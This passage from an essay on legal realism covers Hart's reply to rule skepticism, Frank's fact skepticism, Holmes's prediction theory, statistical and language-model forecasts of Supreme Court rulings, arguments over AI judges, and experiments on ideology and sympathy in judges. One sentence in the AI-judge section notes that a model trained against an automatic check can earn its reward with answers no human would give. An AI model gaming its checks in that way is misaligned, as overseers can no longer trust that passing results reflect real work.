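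The remedy in this area was to write the hidden reason into the law. Llewellyn later led the drafting of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute for American states. Its article on sales requires merchants to observe reasonable standards of fair dealing, so a judge who thinks a buyer is cheating can now give that as the legal reason.

Leiter concedes that the realists were clearer about the patterns than about what produced them. They pointed to judges' professional training and experience but offered little further explanation. Oliphant and Llewellyn also found their patterns in cases already decided, and a clever reader can often find some pattern in a small group of old cases. Successful predictions of new decisions would have been much more convincing.

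### Hart's reply

The English philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic reply to rule skepticism, using the example of a rule against vehicles in a park. An ordinary car falls within the rule's settled core, while a bicycle falls in what he called the penumbra, where it is unclear whether the word "vehicle" applies. Drivers routinely keep their cars out of parks without a court ruling. As Schauer (2008) explains, Hart thought the realists' fundamental mistake was to treat disputes in the penumbra, which often end up in court, as representative of law in general.

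Hart developed the point in chapter 7 of *The Concept of Law* (1961), *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*. He argued that law has to govern large groups through general rules, and that this works only because people can recognize for themselves most of the acts that a rule covers. He granted that courts have discretion at the fringe, but he held that a rule is still a rule even if nobody can list all its exceptions. He thought some skeptics had given up on rules because they expected too much of them.

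Hart holds in the same chapter that a judge who decides intuitively is still following a rule if she was already disposed to observe it and would cite it to justify her decision. She is much like the umpire who calls strikes without thinking about the rule. But this test doesn't help an outsider tell the experienced judge in the deposit case from the one who ruled against the landlord for sneering, since both would cite the deadline if challenged.

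Leiter replies that most realists never made the claim Hart attacked. The realists were writing about litigated cases, especially appeals. Llewellyn limited his claim to cases "doubtful enough to make litigation respectable", and Radin said that courts mostly hear marginal cases. Few people would pay for an appeal over an ordinary car in a park. On this reading, Hart and the realists agree about easy cases, and there is no reason to think law is indeterminate everywhere.

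Hart and Llewellyn still disagree about where the doubt comes from. Hart traced it to the vagueness of general words. Llewellyn traced it to conflicting methods of interpretation, which can make a rule's application uncertain even when its words are clear. For example, a lawyer who wants to get an ambulance into a park that bans vehicles can concede that it is a vehicle and cite the canon against absurd results. Leiter says that Hart never dealt with this argument. Llewellyn's explanation seems to me the stronger one for appeals, where both sides usually have a canon or a precedent to cite.

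Leiter's defense implies that, if hard cases are more likely to produce appeals, anyone who judges the law by reading appellate opinions is relying on a skewed sample of legal decisions. The complaint that a competent judge could have written the opposite opinion will be true of these opinions much more often than of disputes that people settle by looking up the rule.

### The argument and the facts

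Rule skepticism gives readers a reason to distrust the legal argument in an opinion, but they can check that argument because the legal materials are public. A reader can look up a canon of interpretation that counters the one the judge used, and the losing side can raise it on appeal.

Fact skepticism is about the findings of fact that come before the legal argument in an opinion. The deposit case looked easy to check with a statute and a calendar only because both sides accepted the date. Suppose the landlord swears that he handed the tenant a list on day twenty-five, and she swears that he didn't. He sneers at her as he testifies, and the judge disbelieves him. Judges are supposed to watch how witnesses behave, so the sneer may have been legitimate evidence that he was lying, or it may just have made the judge dislike him. The judge may not know which. The opinion will state that the landlord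 gave the tenant no list before day forty-one, and the legal reasoning based on that finding will be sound.

Frank made the same point with two imaginary judges, Alpha and Beta, who try the same case about a promissory note. They believe different witnesses and reach opposite results, yet they state the law identically in their opinions. Precedent doesn't solve the problem, because a court must decide the facts of its own case before it can follow an earlier one with similar facts.

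Appeals seldom correct mistakes about facts. In Frank's example, Mr. Angry sues Mr. Brash for hitting him in the eye. One witness saw the blow, but two others swear that they were with Brash all day and that it never happened. If the trial judge believes the single witness, nobody can say he was wrong, and the higher court will accept his finding because it has only a transcript, which leaves out the witnesses' faces and voices. Frank used the name "Upper-Court Myth" for the beliefs that unclear rules cause most legal uncertainty and that appeals can correct most of the mistakes trial courts make. He made the argument to the general public in *Courts on Trial*, where he complained that lawyers half believe "stork stories" about where decisions come from. Neumann (1950) reviewed the book in *Faces on the Court House Steps*.

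Federal trial judges must write findings in most civil cases they try without a jury, but Frank doubted that this reveals much. The findings report what the judge says he believed, and no one may cross-examine him about it. McLellan, a former federal judge, objected to extending the requirement to criminal cases, saying that judges would unconsciously design the findings to support a conclusion they had already reached.

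Frank thought that few judges falsify findings on purpose, though he had no figures. He did know of one who had. As a young lawyer, he represented a woman in a week-long trial before an able judge, who ruled for the other side on every doubtful question of evidence but then decided the case in her favor, with strong findings of fact. Frank learned why only because he happened to meet the judge a year later. The judge said he had made up his mind on the first day that she was a fine, hard-working woman who shouldn't lose her property to a rich opponent. He thought the opponent was right about the law, so he decided to "lick him on the facts". He had ruled for the opponent on the evidence questions to leave him nothing to appeal.

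## Holmes's prediction theory and machine forecasts of court decisions

Rule skeptics and fact skeptics disagreed about where legal uncertainty comes from, but both judged legal rules by how well they help a lawyer predict what a court will do. This test came from Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., who set it out in "The Path of the Law" in 1897, when he was a judge on Massachusetts's highest court. Researchers now make such predictions with computer programs, the best of which correctly forecast about four in five of the US Supreme Court's decisions in a recent term. This is weaker support for the realists than it sounds, because someone who knew nothing about the law or the justices could have come fairly close.

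### The bad man and his lawyer

Holmes told an audience at a law school to look at the law as a bad man would. The bad man does not care about doing right or whether a rule follows from an ethical principle. He wants to keep his money and stay out of jail, so he wants to know what the Massachusetts courts are likely to do to him. Holmes said he meant nothing more by "law" than "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". On this view, a duty to keep a contract is just a prediction that a person who breaks it will have to pay damages.

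Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, points out that Holmes expected lawyers to make these predictions by ordinary legal research, in case reports, treatises and statutes going back six hundred years. An opinion can help the bad man's lawyer predict what the court will do next time even if it is a rationalization, as long as the court sticks to it.

Holmes did suspect that opinions leave out the real grounds of decisions. "You can give any conclusion a logical form," he said in the same address. He thought the logic hid a judgment, often an unconscious one, about which of two competing policies matters more, and he wanted judges to weigh the policies openly. This is the cause charge, made thirty-two years before Hutcheson's article on the hunch.

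### A judge does not predict herself

H. L. A. Hart thought Holmes's definition fails when a judge tries to use it. If law is a prophecy of what courts will do, then the judge in the deposit case who asks what the law requires is asking what she herself will do. She could find from her old rulings that she sides with the tenant 95% of the time when the landlord's list is late, but that figure is not a reason to side with this tenant. Her reason is that the landlord missed the deadline. Hart called this way of treating a rule the internal point of view. People who take it use the rule as a guide and to criticize those who break it, while an outside observer only records that courts tend to make late landlords pay.

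Hart also compared a court of last resort to the official scorer of a game. The scorer's rulings are final, and players may want to predict them, but the scorer is supposed to apply a scoring rule and can misapply it. If the score were by definition whatever the scorer announces, people would be playing a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion". Likewise, if law were only a prediction of what the highest court will do, that court could never make a mistake about the law.

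Defenders of Holmes usually reply that he was describing the lawyer's standpoint. He began by telling his student audience that they were studying a profession, and that people pay lawyers because courts can call on the power of the state. A client who has to choose between paying and fighting needs a forecast. Holmes had been a judge for fourteen years, and presumably didn't decide cases by predicting his own rulings. The reply works, but accepting it means giving up the idea that law is only prediction, because the judges whose decisions the lawyer predicts are trying to answer a different question.

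Accurate forecasts could tempt judges to ask what a court will do, as a lawyer would, instead of what it should do. Stiglitz quotes Chief Justice John Roberts as worrying, in March 2026, that it might take "a great deal of courage" to rule against a confident algorithmic prediction. In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber imagines a country whose only judge is a language model. A citizen can type in what he would like to do and learn whether it is legal, and the model is certain to rule the same way if the state later prosecutes him.

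The program would give Holmes's "bad man" nearly everything he wants, because he could learn in advance how it would rule. But Kieffaber also stipulates that the program reads statutes with perfect accuracy, which makes sense only if a statute has a meaning independent of the program's answer. Otherwise the program is playing what H.L.A. Hart called "scorer's discretion," a game in which the score is whatever the scorer says it is, with the small improvement that players know the score in advance.

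### What a forecaster has to beat

The Supreme Court chooses which cases it hears, and it tends to choose those in which it suspects the lower court got the law wrong. Most of its decisions are therefore reversals. Stiglitz's test covers 56 decisions from the term that began in October 2024, and 41 of them were reversals. Predicting reversal every time would have been correct for 73% of the cases. It would also have been correct for 65% of the justices' votes, since 328 of the 501 were to reverse. The 2024 term was not unusual. *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* (Feldman, 2026) reports that the side that asks the Court to hear a case has historically won at least 66% of the time.

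In 2004, Theodore Ruger and colleagues published the best-known early contest between a computer program and legal experts. Their program used six facts about each case of the 2002 term: the court it came from, the area of law, the type of party on each side, whether the ruling below was liberal or conservative, and whether the party appealing claimed a violation of the Constitution. They also asked 71 law professors and 12 appellate lawyers for forecasts in their own fields. The program got 75% of the cases right. Individual experts got 59% right, and the majority forecast of the experts on each case was right 66% of the time. Yet the program and the experts were about equally good at predicting the votes of individual justices. Feldman explains that a forecaster can be right about most of the votes in a case and still miss the winner by misjudging the pivotal justices.

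Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016) studied a much longer period, from 1816 to 2015, with more than 240,000 votes and 28,000 cases. They used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees, and tested it only on cases later than the ones it was trained on. It correctly predicted 70% of case outcomes and 72% of votes, which beat their baselines.

Stiglitz then ran versions of both methods on the 2024 term, next to a new model.

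| Forecaster, 2024 term | Votes | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Always "reverse" | 65% | 73% |
| Six-fact program | 68% | 72% |
| Random forest | 68% | 75% |
| Random forest, using only what was known at oral argument | 68% | 73% |
| New model, without oral argument | 70% | 71% |
| New model | 74% | 82% |
| Leading human crowd | 80% | 76% |

Stiglitz built the new model by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that anyone can download, on the justices' votes from the 2010 to 2023 terms. For each case, the model received information that other language models had extracted from the lower court's decision, the briefs and the transcript of oral argument. It received no press commentary and had to forecast as soon as the argument ended. It estimated how likely each justice was to vote to reverse, and a simulation turned these estimates into a forecast for the case.

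The model's 82% accuracy means it predicted 46 of 56 cases correctly. It identified seven of the Court's fifteen affirmances and wrongly predicted two others, so it got five more cases right than someone who always predicts reversal. Without the transcripts it got 40 right, one fewer than that person, so its whole advantage in predicting which side won came from the justices' questions.

The human crowd is FantasySCOTUS, an online league whose players forecast each justice's vote. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025) reports that the crowd predicted 42 of the 55 cases it counted correctly, or 76.36%. The model beat the crowd by about four cases in a single term, and the crowd had got 83% right the year before. The crowd predicted individual votes better than the model, though it could read commentary and wait until shortly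 before the decision. The league's winner, a politics student with no legal training, predicted nearly 98% of the votes correctly, scoring 4,840 of a possible 4,950 points. He was the best of many players, so luck probably helped. He listened for friendly questions, because justices often press both sides but rarely help the one they are about to vote against.

The model did best in June, when the Court tends to issue its most controversial decisions. It predicted 90% of June decisions correctly, compared with 67% of those from March to May. Stiglitz infers that the June cases are controversial but not legally difficult, since the justices mostly divide along familiar lines.

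Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, found something similar when they gave four general-purpose language models from 2025 every case argued in the next term. Much of the models' accuracy about individual justices came from the Court's usual ideological alignment. Relying on that alignment also led the models to forecast too many ideological splits, particularly in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow, technical grounds.

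A single correct forecast, even an impressive one, shows very little about predictive skill. After the argument in *Chatrie v. United States*, a dispute over police access to cellphone location records, reporters thought the government would probably win. The National Law Review published an experiment in which three legal AI products all predicted a reversal, which would favor Chatrie. The Court ruled 6–3 that the police had carried out a search, as Chatrie argued. But someone who knew nothing about the case should also have guessed a reversal.

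### Forecasts from a finished judgment

A forecast should use only what people could know before the decision, and some well-known studies did not do this. In 2016, Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues trained a program on 584 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The program was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, since the court had found a violation in half of the cases. However, the program's input was the text of the published judgments, with the verdict removed.

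However, a court writes its account of the facts after hearing both sides, and often after it knows who will win. If the judge in the deposit case disbelieves the landlord about an earlier list, a program that reads her finding will correctly predict that the tenant wins, but she has already settled the only disputed question. Jerome Frank's judge, who decided to "lick him on the facts", would have been easy to predict from his findings but very hard from the testimony. Such a program will seem more accurate when courts shape their facts to fit their results.

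Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limitation of their own test in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* They gave GPT-5.4 the facts of 22 freedom-of-expression cases as the European court had written them up, and a list of the precedents the court went on to cite. Even with this help, the model got only 77% to 82% right, depending on the instructions. Always answering "violation" would have scored 77%, one case fewer than the best result. When the instructions spelled out the proper steps of analysis, law students rated the model's reasoning as more thorough (4.45 out of 5, compared with 3.95), but the model got one more case wrong. One case is too small a difference to mean much, but there is no sign in the study that better legal reasoning led to better forecasts.

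### What success says about causes

High forecasting accuracy doesn't by itself support the realists, because a judge who decides as formalists describe, by applying the rules, is also predictable. If rules always determined results, anyone who knew the rules and the facts could predict every case. The ruling of the judge who goes through the deposit statute line by line, for example, is easy to forecast from two dates and a calendar. Realism would gain support if forecasts improved when the forecaster learned who the judge was, with the law and the facts unchanged.

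Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, tested this on 18,937 French appeal court rulings about where children should live after their parents separate. French law lists factors for judges to consider but doesn't rank them, so judges have a lot of freedom. Zambrano trained some models on a single judge's past rulings and a general model on the rulings of many judges. The best single-judge models scored as high as 92.85% on F1, a measure that penalizes both false alarms and misses, while the general model scored 82.63% with 20 to 100 times as much training data. The single-judge models did not carry over well to other judges, as one would expect from Frank's emphasis on individual personality.

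This is decent evidence that the judge matters, but it probably overstates the judge's influence. The programs took the facts from the published rulings, so a model trained on one judge's rulings might learn how that judge describes a father she is about to rule against. Judges also work in different places, so some of the differences between their rulings may come from the families rather than the judges. For example, children went to live with their mothers in 60.5% of the rulings from Agen and 74% of those from Montpellier.

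The Supreme Court forecasts are also hard to interpret because a justice's name stands for a legal philosophy as well as political sympathies. In *Thompson v. United States*, Stiglitz's model predicted that Justices Alito and Thomas would uphold a conviction for making false statements, probably because they seldom side with criminal defendants. Both voted to reverse it. The statute banned "false" statements and didn't mention misleading ones, and both justices put great weight on the exact words of a statute. If that is why they voted to reverse, their votes were predictable in principle from who they are, even though the cause was a legal reason. Experiments that change the politics of a case but not the law are better at separating legal from political influences.

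The importance of oral argument adds to the doubt. A listener can tell from a friendly question which way a justice is leaning, but not whether the reason is the text, a precedent or dislike of one of the parties. Someone could forecast every vote from the justices' tone of voice without learning the reasons for any of the votes.

A litigant also cannot use a forecast as an argument. Stiglitz suggests that a model in the early 1950s would probably have predicted that the families would lose *Brown v. Board of Education*, because the Court had refused for decades to overrule its approval of segregation. That prediction would have been reasonable and might have persuaded the families to settle, but it would not have been a reason for the Court to keep schools segregated.

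### A correct answer without a rationale

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, bases an argument against AI judges on this difference between predictions and reasons, and the argument is meant to hold however good the technology gets. In the paper's thought experiment, a "syntax monster" can predict, word for word, what a human judge would write, using only statistical patterns in other texts. People give it the judge's job, and it orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. When Tom asks why, he finds excellent legal reasons in the monster's opinion, because a human judge would have given them. But the order rests on the fact that some strings of characters tend to follow others, not on those reasons, and Tom could fairly laugh at that and walk away. Nobody would have this complaint about a monster that replaced an economist, since people want only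 an accurate number from a market forecast.

The argument's first premise is that in any legal system worth having, a valid decision must rest on a rationale, meaning a consideration meant to justify the result, even if it fails to. Ebrahimi Afrouzi counts "there is a rule that says so" as a rationale even when the rule is a bad one. The second premise is that current kinds of AI system, however much they improve, decide by correlation, and a correlation isn't meant to justify anything. If both premises are true, an AI judge's decision has no rationale, even when it is correct and comes with a persuasive opinion.

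The law professor Eugene Volokh rejects the first premise. In his view, an AI judge should give reasons that support its decision but need not explain how it reached that decision, much as Wasserstrom thought a vaccine could be good even if a scientist drew it from a hat. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that in many cases nobody knows the right outcome beforehand, and several outcomes may be defensible. One of them is right partly because a defensible process produced it, and a process that relies on correlations is worse in this respect than one that relies on reasons. This is a good answer for hard cases, and it is close to the complaint of the company that loses to Judge Bridlegoose's dice. It is weaker when the law allows only one result, as in the deposit case with agreed dates.

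A better reply disputes the second premise. Suppose a language model rules for the tenant and cites the missed deadline. If day forty-one is changed to day twenty, it rules for the landlord, but making the landlord rude doesn't change the ruling. If this pattern holds over hundreds of varied files, it is hard to deny that the model decides on the basis of the deadline. Every step inside the model is arithmetic, but the individual cells in a judge's brain don't justify anything either.

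Ebrahimi Afrouzi anticipates the comparison with brains and says it mixes up two levels. On this view, brain cells correspond to a computer's circuits, and the statistical processing corresponds to the judge's conscious reasoning, which is where justification happens. But this assumes that statistics is the highest level at which anyone can truthfully describe the program, which is the point in dispute. A chess program also does nothing but arithmetic, yet we can still truthfully say that it moved the rook because the queen was under attack.

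Ebrahimi Afrouzi also maintains that such a system can only predict what people would regard as correct. This fairly describes his example, a program trained to flag the posts a human moderator would flag. It describes less well a model rewarded in training for answers that pass an automatic check, because that model can earn the reward with an answer no human would have given.

He could still object that responding to a fact is different from treating it as a reason. A thermostat responds to the temperature, but nobody thinks it has a view about how warm the room ought to be. Changing the dates in a file can't establish that a program has what Hart called the internal point of view, but it can't establish that a human judge has it either. Ebrahimi Afrouzi concedes that, as far as an observer can tell, a human judge's stated rationale may not be the real basis of her decision, though he thinks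 we can only suspect this of people and can be certain of it with machines. That certainty comes from his assumption about how the machines work. The tenant's landlord, who wants to know whether he lost because of the deadline or because of his manners, would learn more from the altered files than from that assumption.

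## Experiments on ideology in legal judgment

Researchers can test whether politics affects judges' rulings by writing two versions of an invented case that differ in a single detail and giving each version to half of a group of judges. If the detail is political and legally irrelevant, and liberal and conservative judges respond to it in opposite ways, then politics has affected their rulings, whatever reasons they might give. The fullest experiment of this kind found a large effect in ordinary Americans and none in judges, which counts against the view that legal reasoning merely rationalizes political preferences. But the experiment used only two cases, and most of the judges agreed on how to decide each one.

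### Motivated reasoning, policy and method

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence or arguments so as to reach a conclusion one already prefers, usually without noticing. The Cultural Cognition Project's *They saw a statutory ambiguity* describes the earliest demonstration, in which researchers showed students from two Ivy League colleges a film of a football game between their schools. The students tended to think the referee was right when a call helped their own team and wrong when it hurt. A new loyalty can have a similar effect. Spamann (2024) describes experiments in which students randomly assigned to one side of a dispute overestimated that side's case after half an hour of preparation. These results suggest that Hutcheson's judge, who becomes an advocate for a solution as soon as he has one in view, may overestimate the case for it.

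A judge's reasoning is ideologically motivated if she reads an unclear statute in favor of the side her political group wants to win, while believing that she is only reading the statute. In that case, the cause charge is true of her opinion, but the sincerity charge is false.

Some judges choose policies knowingly, which differs from rationalizing without realizing it. In a 2017 interview that Lu and Chen (2025) quote in *Motivated Reasoning in the Field*, the retiring appeals judge Richard Posner (the father of Eric Posner, who studies AI judges) said that he first asked what a sensible resolution would be and then checked whether a Supreme Court precedent stood in the way. He said such precedents are "often extremely easy to get around." One may object to this method, but Posner knew he was using it.

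Other judges disagree sincerely about how to read the law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans "restraint of trade" and leaves courts to decide what that means. Justice William Douglas thought the Act was meant to keep economic power dispersed. Robert Bork, a professor who became a judge, thought it was meant to protect consumers. Each theory suited its holder's politics, but courts can't apply the statute without some such theory, and both men argued for theirs in public. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) distinguish values that the law itself calls on, as the Sherman Act does, from values outside it, such as wanting a party to lose because of his religion. They count only the influence of outside values as bias.

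### What voting records show

According to the attitudinal model, popularized by the political scientists Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth, Supreme Court justices vote for the policies they prefer, and law explains little. Law & Liberty's *How Much Judicial Politicization is There?* reports their 2002 argument that the justices' political opinions accounted for 70 percent of decisions in search-and-seizure cases. That figure would mean more alongside a baseline, like the "always reverse" rule that the forecasts had to beat. Miles and Sunstein (2008), in *The New Legal Realism*, note that studies testing this model against a "legal model" often reject the legal one. They also cite a finding that justices' votes follow the ideology of the appointing president more closely than appeals judges' votes do. But Alma Cohen found that politics influences a much wider variety of appeals court cases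 than scholars had thought, as reported in ProMarket's *The Pervasive Influence of Political Affiliation on Circuit Court Decisions* (2024).

The correlation is real, but it doesn't show how any judge reasoned, partly because of how researchers label votes. They usually count a ruling for a union as liberal and a ruling for management as conservative, so a judge who reads the labor statutes as Douglas read the Sherman Act gets the same label as one who just dislikes employers.

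Lawsuits are also a skewed sample of disputes, as Leiter's defense of the realists implied. Kahan and colleagues point out that this can make ideology look far more common in legal reasoning than it is. But if all the judges in some place share a bias, lawyers will not bring cases they would lose because of it, and the records will understate the bias.

Stephenson (2009), in *Legal Realism for Economists*, objects that many of these studies treat law as a set of rules that would lead every judge to the same answer, so they count any difference between judges as evidence against law's influence. Stephenson's example is an employee who is fired after complaining to her boss about unpaid overtime. The legal question is whether a statute that protects employees who complain to the government also protects her. Federal appeals courts have disagreed on a question like this, and each answer has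 a respectable canon of interpretation to support it. If liberal judges protect her more often than conservative ones, that is compatible with motivated reasoning, with open policy choice and with two sincere theories of how to read statutes.

### Votes on speech the justices like

Free-speech cases allow a sharper test, because a justice with a general theory of free speech ought to apply it equally to speakers they agree with and speakers they oppose. In *Do Justices Defend the Speech They Hate?* (2018), Epstein, Parker and Segal analyzed 4,644 votes by 33 justices in 530 cases decided over six decades. They labeled the speech in each case as liberal (an antiwar protest, for example) or conservative (an anti-abortion protest). They then estimated how likely justices of different ideologies were to vote for the speaker, holding other features of the case at their averages. When the challenged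 law was liberal, the most liberal justices had a 92% chance of supporting liberal speech and a 52% chance of supporting conservative speech. For the most conservative justices, the figures were 12% and 45%. The pattern was much the same for conservative laws.

Honest disagreement about method explains this less easily than it would explain a plain split between liberals and conservatives. It could still be the explanation, because the two groups of cases differ legally as well as politically. The study counts advertising as conservative speech and challenges to obscenity laws as liberal, and a justice could have a theory under which one deserves less protection than the other.

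The raw votes are another reason for caution. Conservative justices supported 38% of liberal speech claims and 57% of conservative ones, but this may not be favoritism, since justices in the ideological middle had almost the same record (38% and 55%). Perhaps the moderates were more conservative than their scores, or perhaps the conservative speakers tended to have better cases. If they did have better cases, accounting for that would remove most of the conservative justices' gap and widen the liberal justices' gap in the other direction (they supported 76% of liberal claims and 55% of conservative ones).

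An early version of the study also set off a dispute about how the cases were labeled. One critic wanted to classify them by who was speaking rather than by what was said. Epstein, Parker and Segal replied in *A Response to a Critique of Our Study on In-Group Bias* (2014) that he had examined only about a quarter of their 1,548 main coding decisions, and that this sample was not random. Relabeling the cases by speaker later gave nearly the same results. The law professor Carolyn Shapiro still advised treating the conclusions with some skepticism.

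Epstein and colleagues say that favoritism toward one's own side explains which outcome a justice wants, and that motivated reasoning is how she would then find a justification for it. That reasoning would happen while she works on the opinion, so a study of votes can't detect it.

### Water in the desert

Kahan and colleagues avoided the problems with voting records by writing their own cases. They recruited 253 state judges, about half of them from appeals courts, along with 217 lawyers, 284 law students and a nationally representative sample of 800 adults. Each participant had to rule on two unclear statutes as a judge would.

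In the first problem, a statute banned leaving "junk" or "other debris" in a national wildlife preserve. The defendants had left 400 refillable ten-gallon water containers in protected desert near the Mexican border. Half of the participants read that the defendants were aid workers who had left the water for people entering the country illegally. The other half read that they were construction workers who planned to drink it while they built a border fence, a difference that has no bearing on whether useful containers are debris.

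The other problem involved a police officer who leaked confidential information from an investigation. The statute made it a crime to "knowingly violate" a ban on such leaks. The officer knew the information was confidential, but he said he had not known about the ban. He has a defense if "knowingly" applies to the ban as well as to the leak. The Supreme Court has read similar statutes both ways. In one version, the officer warned a center offering abortion services that a job applicant belonged to an anti-abortion group. In the other, he warned a religious center that counseled against abortion about an applicant from a pro-choice group.

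Kahan and colleagues asked four questions about values at the end, after the rulings, so that the questions would not stir up political loyalties beforehand. They used the answers to sort people by whether they favored hierarchy or equality, and individual freedom or collective responsibility.

Changing the defendants strongly affected the public's judgments. Among people who favored hierarchy and individual freedom, 77% found a violation when aid workers left the water but only 41% when construction workers did. Among people who favored equality and collective responsibility, the figures were 52% and 74%. The police problem divided the public less. When the officer had helped the anti-abortion center, 60% of those who favored equality and individual freedom found a violation, against 39% of those who favored hierarchy and collective responsibility. When he had helped the abortion-rights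 side, the two groups found violations at almost the same rate.

Most judges and most lawyers ruled that the containers were not debris and that the officer had broken the law, in both versions and regardless of their values. The table shows how many percentage points more likely people in each group were to find a violation when that ruling fit their values than when it conflicted with them, averaged over both problems.

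| Group | Estimated effect of values | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 22 points | 16 to 28 |
| Law students | 12 points | −2 to 26 |
| Lawyers | 2 points | −12 to 16 |
| Judges | −5 points | −17 to 7 |

The negative figure for judges means they leaned slightly against their own side, by an amount that could easily be chance. The data fit a true effect of zero about twenty times better than an effect of ten points, but less than three times better than an effect of five, so a small bias is still possible.

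The same judges were no more neutral than other people outside the law. When Kahan and colleagues asked about the risks of climate change and legal marijuana, judges and lawyers split along the same lines as the public. Kahan and colleagues conclude that legal training and experience protect legal judgment without protecting judgment in general. They credit the sense of the situation that Llewellyn described, and compare it to the way a strong chess player sees a position. Since lawyers did about as well as judges, the protection probably doesn't come from practice at being neutral on the bench. (Nobody assigned people to law school at random, so the lawyers may have differed from the public in other ways to begin with.)

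This is direct evidence against the cause charge for these two cases, at least where politics is the supposed hidden cause. A judge who ruled for the aid workers and wrote only about the meaning of "debris" would not have been hiding a political motive that decided the case. Many readers would still suspect her of it because, as Kahan and colleagues point out, people who interpret a statute to favor their own side tend to see bias in a neutral ruling that goes against them.

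### Students, clerks and other judges

Earlier experiments had been less favorable to the legal profession. The political scientists Eileen Braman and Thomas Nelson studied whether people's politics affect how they judge the analogy between a discrimination dispute and an earlier case. That judgment determines whether a precedent like *Snell* covers the house painter, so it is a likely place for motivated reasoning. Their 2007 article reported that legal training did not seem to weaken the effect. In a later book, Braman argued that even judges who believe they are being objective tend to find authority more convincing when it agrees with their attitudes.

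Kahan and colleagues object that Braman and Nelson tested students rather than judges. The results from their own study, in which students fell between the public and the lawyers, fit this objection fairly well. Kahan and colleagues also object that Braman and Nelson's problem set free speech against protection from discrimination, a conflict that a judge can resolve only by using values that the law itself invites. But Spamann notes that law clerks were also among those who showed political bias in this line of research, which includes work by Furgeson and colleagues. Clerks draft most American opinions, so a court with neutral judges could still issue opinions whose choice of precedents favors one political side.

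A 1999 experiment by Richard Redding and Dickon Reppucci, which Kahan and colleagues describe, asked judges and law students about research on whether the death penalty deters crime. In both groups, participants' politics correlated with how much weight they gave the research in deciding whether the death penalty was constitutional. Politics influenced the students' views on whether a court should admit the research as evidence, but not the judges'. The result supports the distinction between values inside and outside the law, because the constitutional question calls for moral judgment and the evidence question mostly doesn't.

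The largest body of evidence on sitting judges comes from *Judicial Politics and Decisionmaking* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2017), which reports 25 experiments with more than 2,200 judges on bankruptcy, criminal and civil cases. Overall, political ideology had either no effect or an effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation. On a yes-or-no question that splits judges evenly, that effect would mean roughly 56% of one political group saying yes and 44% of the other. Rachlinski and colleagues call this very little, and it is far smaller than the attitudinal model would suggest, though it may feel larger to a litigant who can't choose the judge.

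### How far the estimates reach

The judges in Kahan's study were volunteers, most of whom answered a request sent to people attending judicial conferences. Judges who care about reasoning well were probably more likely to volunteer, and the participants had a reason to be careful because they knew that researchers were studying legal reasoning. The study therefore probably underestimates bias among judges in general. Because all the participants were state judges, the study also provides little evidence about Supreme Court justices, whose votes follow politics most closely and whom presidents choose partly for their views.

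The effect of low stakes is less clear. A judge who rules on imaginary aid workers will not lose an election or a friend over it, which suggests that politics has more influence in real cases. But the public responded strongly to the same imaginary workers, and real cases also involve opposing lawyers, colleagues and the prospect of an appeal. Evidence from real opinions is mixed. Lu and Chen used language-processing software on federal appeals opinions from 1891 to 2013 and found a consistent but modest partisan slant in which earlier cases judges cited. *Motivated Reasoning in the Field* (Ash, Chen and Lu, 2018), an earlier paper from the same project, looked at judges under closer scrutiny. On divided panels and as midterm elections approached, judges dissented more often, but their writing and citations became less partisan. Judges shortlisted for the Supreme Court, however, chose their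 precedents in a more partisan way. Judges seem to be less partisan under scrutiny and more so when they hope for promotion, though these patterns come from decided cases and have the usual selection problems.

The most serious limit is that both problems may have had a fairly clear answer for anyone with legal training. Kahan and colleagues say the statutes were truly ambiguous, since neither dictionaries nor grammar settled their meaning. But every law student learns that ignorance of the law is usually no excuse, and between 82% and 95% of lawyers, depending on their values and the version of the problem, ruled against the officer. When lawyers agree this much, their politics can have little visible effect. In the kind of statistical model the study used, an effect large enough to move an evenly divided group from 40% to 60% would move a group near 90% by only about seven points, which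 is the top of the judges' interval. Lawyers were more divided on the water problem, where between a quarter and two fifths found a violation. Their values made no visible difference there, but the margin of error for that problem alone was 22 points either way.

Voting records have the opposite defect, because they leave out most of the easy disputes. Both kinds of study are consistent with judges being close to neutral when most lawyers agree on the answer and following their politics when lawyers are evenly split. Hutcheson wrote about cases that split lawyers. To test whether judges follow their politics in those cases, researchers would need to find a legal problem that divides lawyers evenly, and then vary who left the water in the desert.

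## Experiments on sympathy, irrelevant facts and the reasons judges then write

In *Heart Versus Head*, Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015) gave 508 judges a legal problem about a forged visa. It divided them almost evenly, with 52% of those who answered ruling against the defendant. The experiment varied how likable he was, not his politics, and judges ruled for the likable version more often. Other researchers have asked judges for written reasons as well as rulings, which makes their experiments the most direct test of the charge that opinions are rationalizations. In the best known of these, the defendant's background and attitude seem to have changed many of the rulings, but the judges hardly mentioned either in their reasons.

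### The father and the hired killer

In the visa case, a Peruvian defendant had bought a fake US visa and pasted it into his genuine passport. The judges had to decide whether this counted as forging an identification document. Half of them read that he was a father who wanted to earn money for his nine-year-old daughter's liver transplant. The other half read that a drug cartel had hired him to track down someone who had stolen its money. His motive has no bearing on the legal question, yet 44% of the judges who read about the father ruled against him, compared with 60% of those who read about the cartel.

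On these figures, if every judge had decided both versions, at least 16 in 100 would have read the same statute differently because of who the defendant was. Nobody can identify those judges, because each judge saw only one version. The judges' political party made no significant difference, although the subject was illegal immigration. Experienced judges were about as susceptible as new ones.

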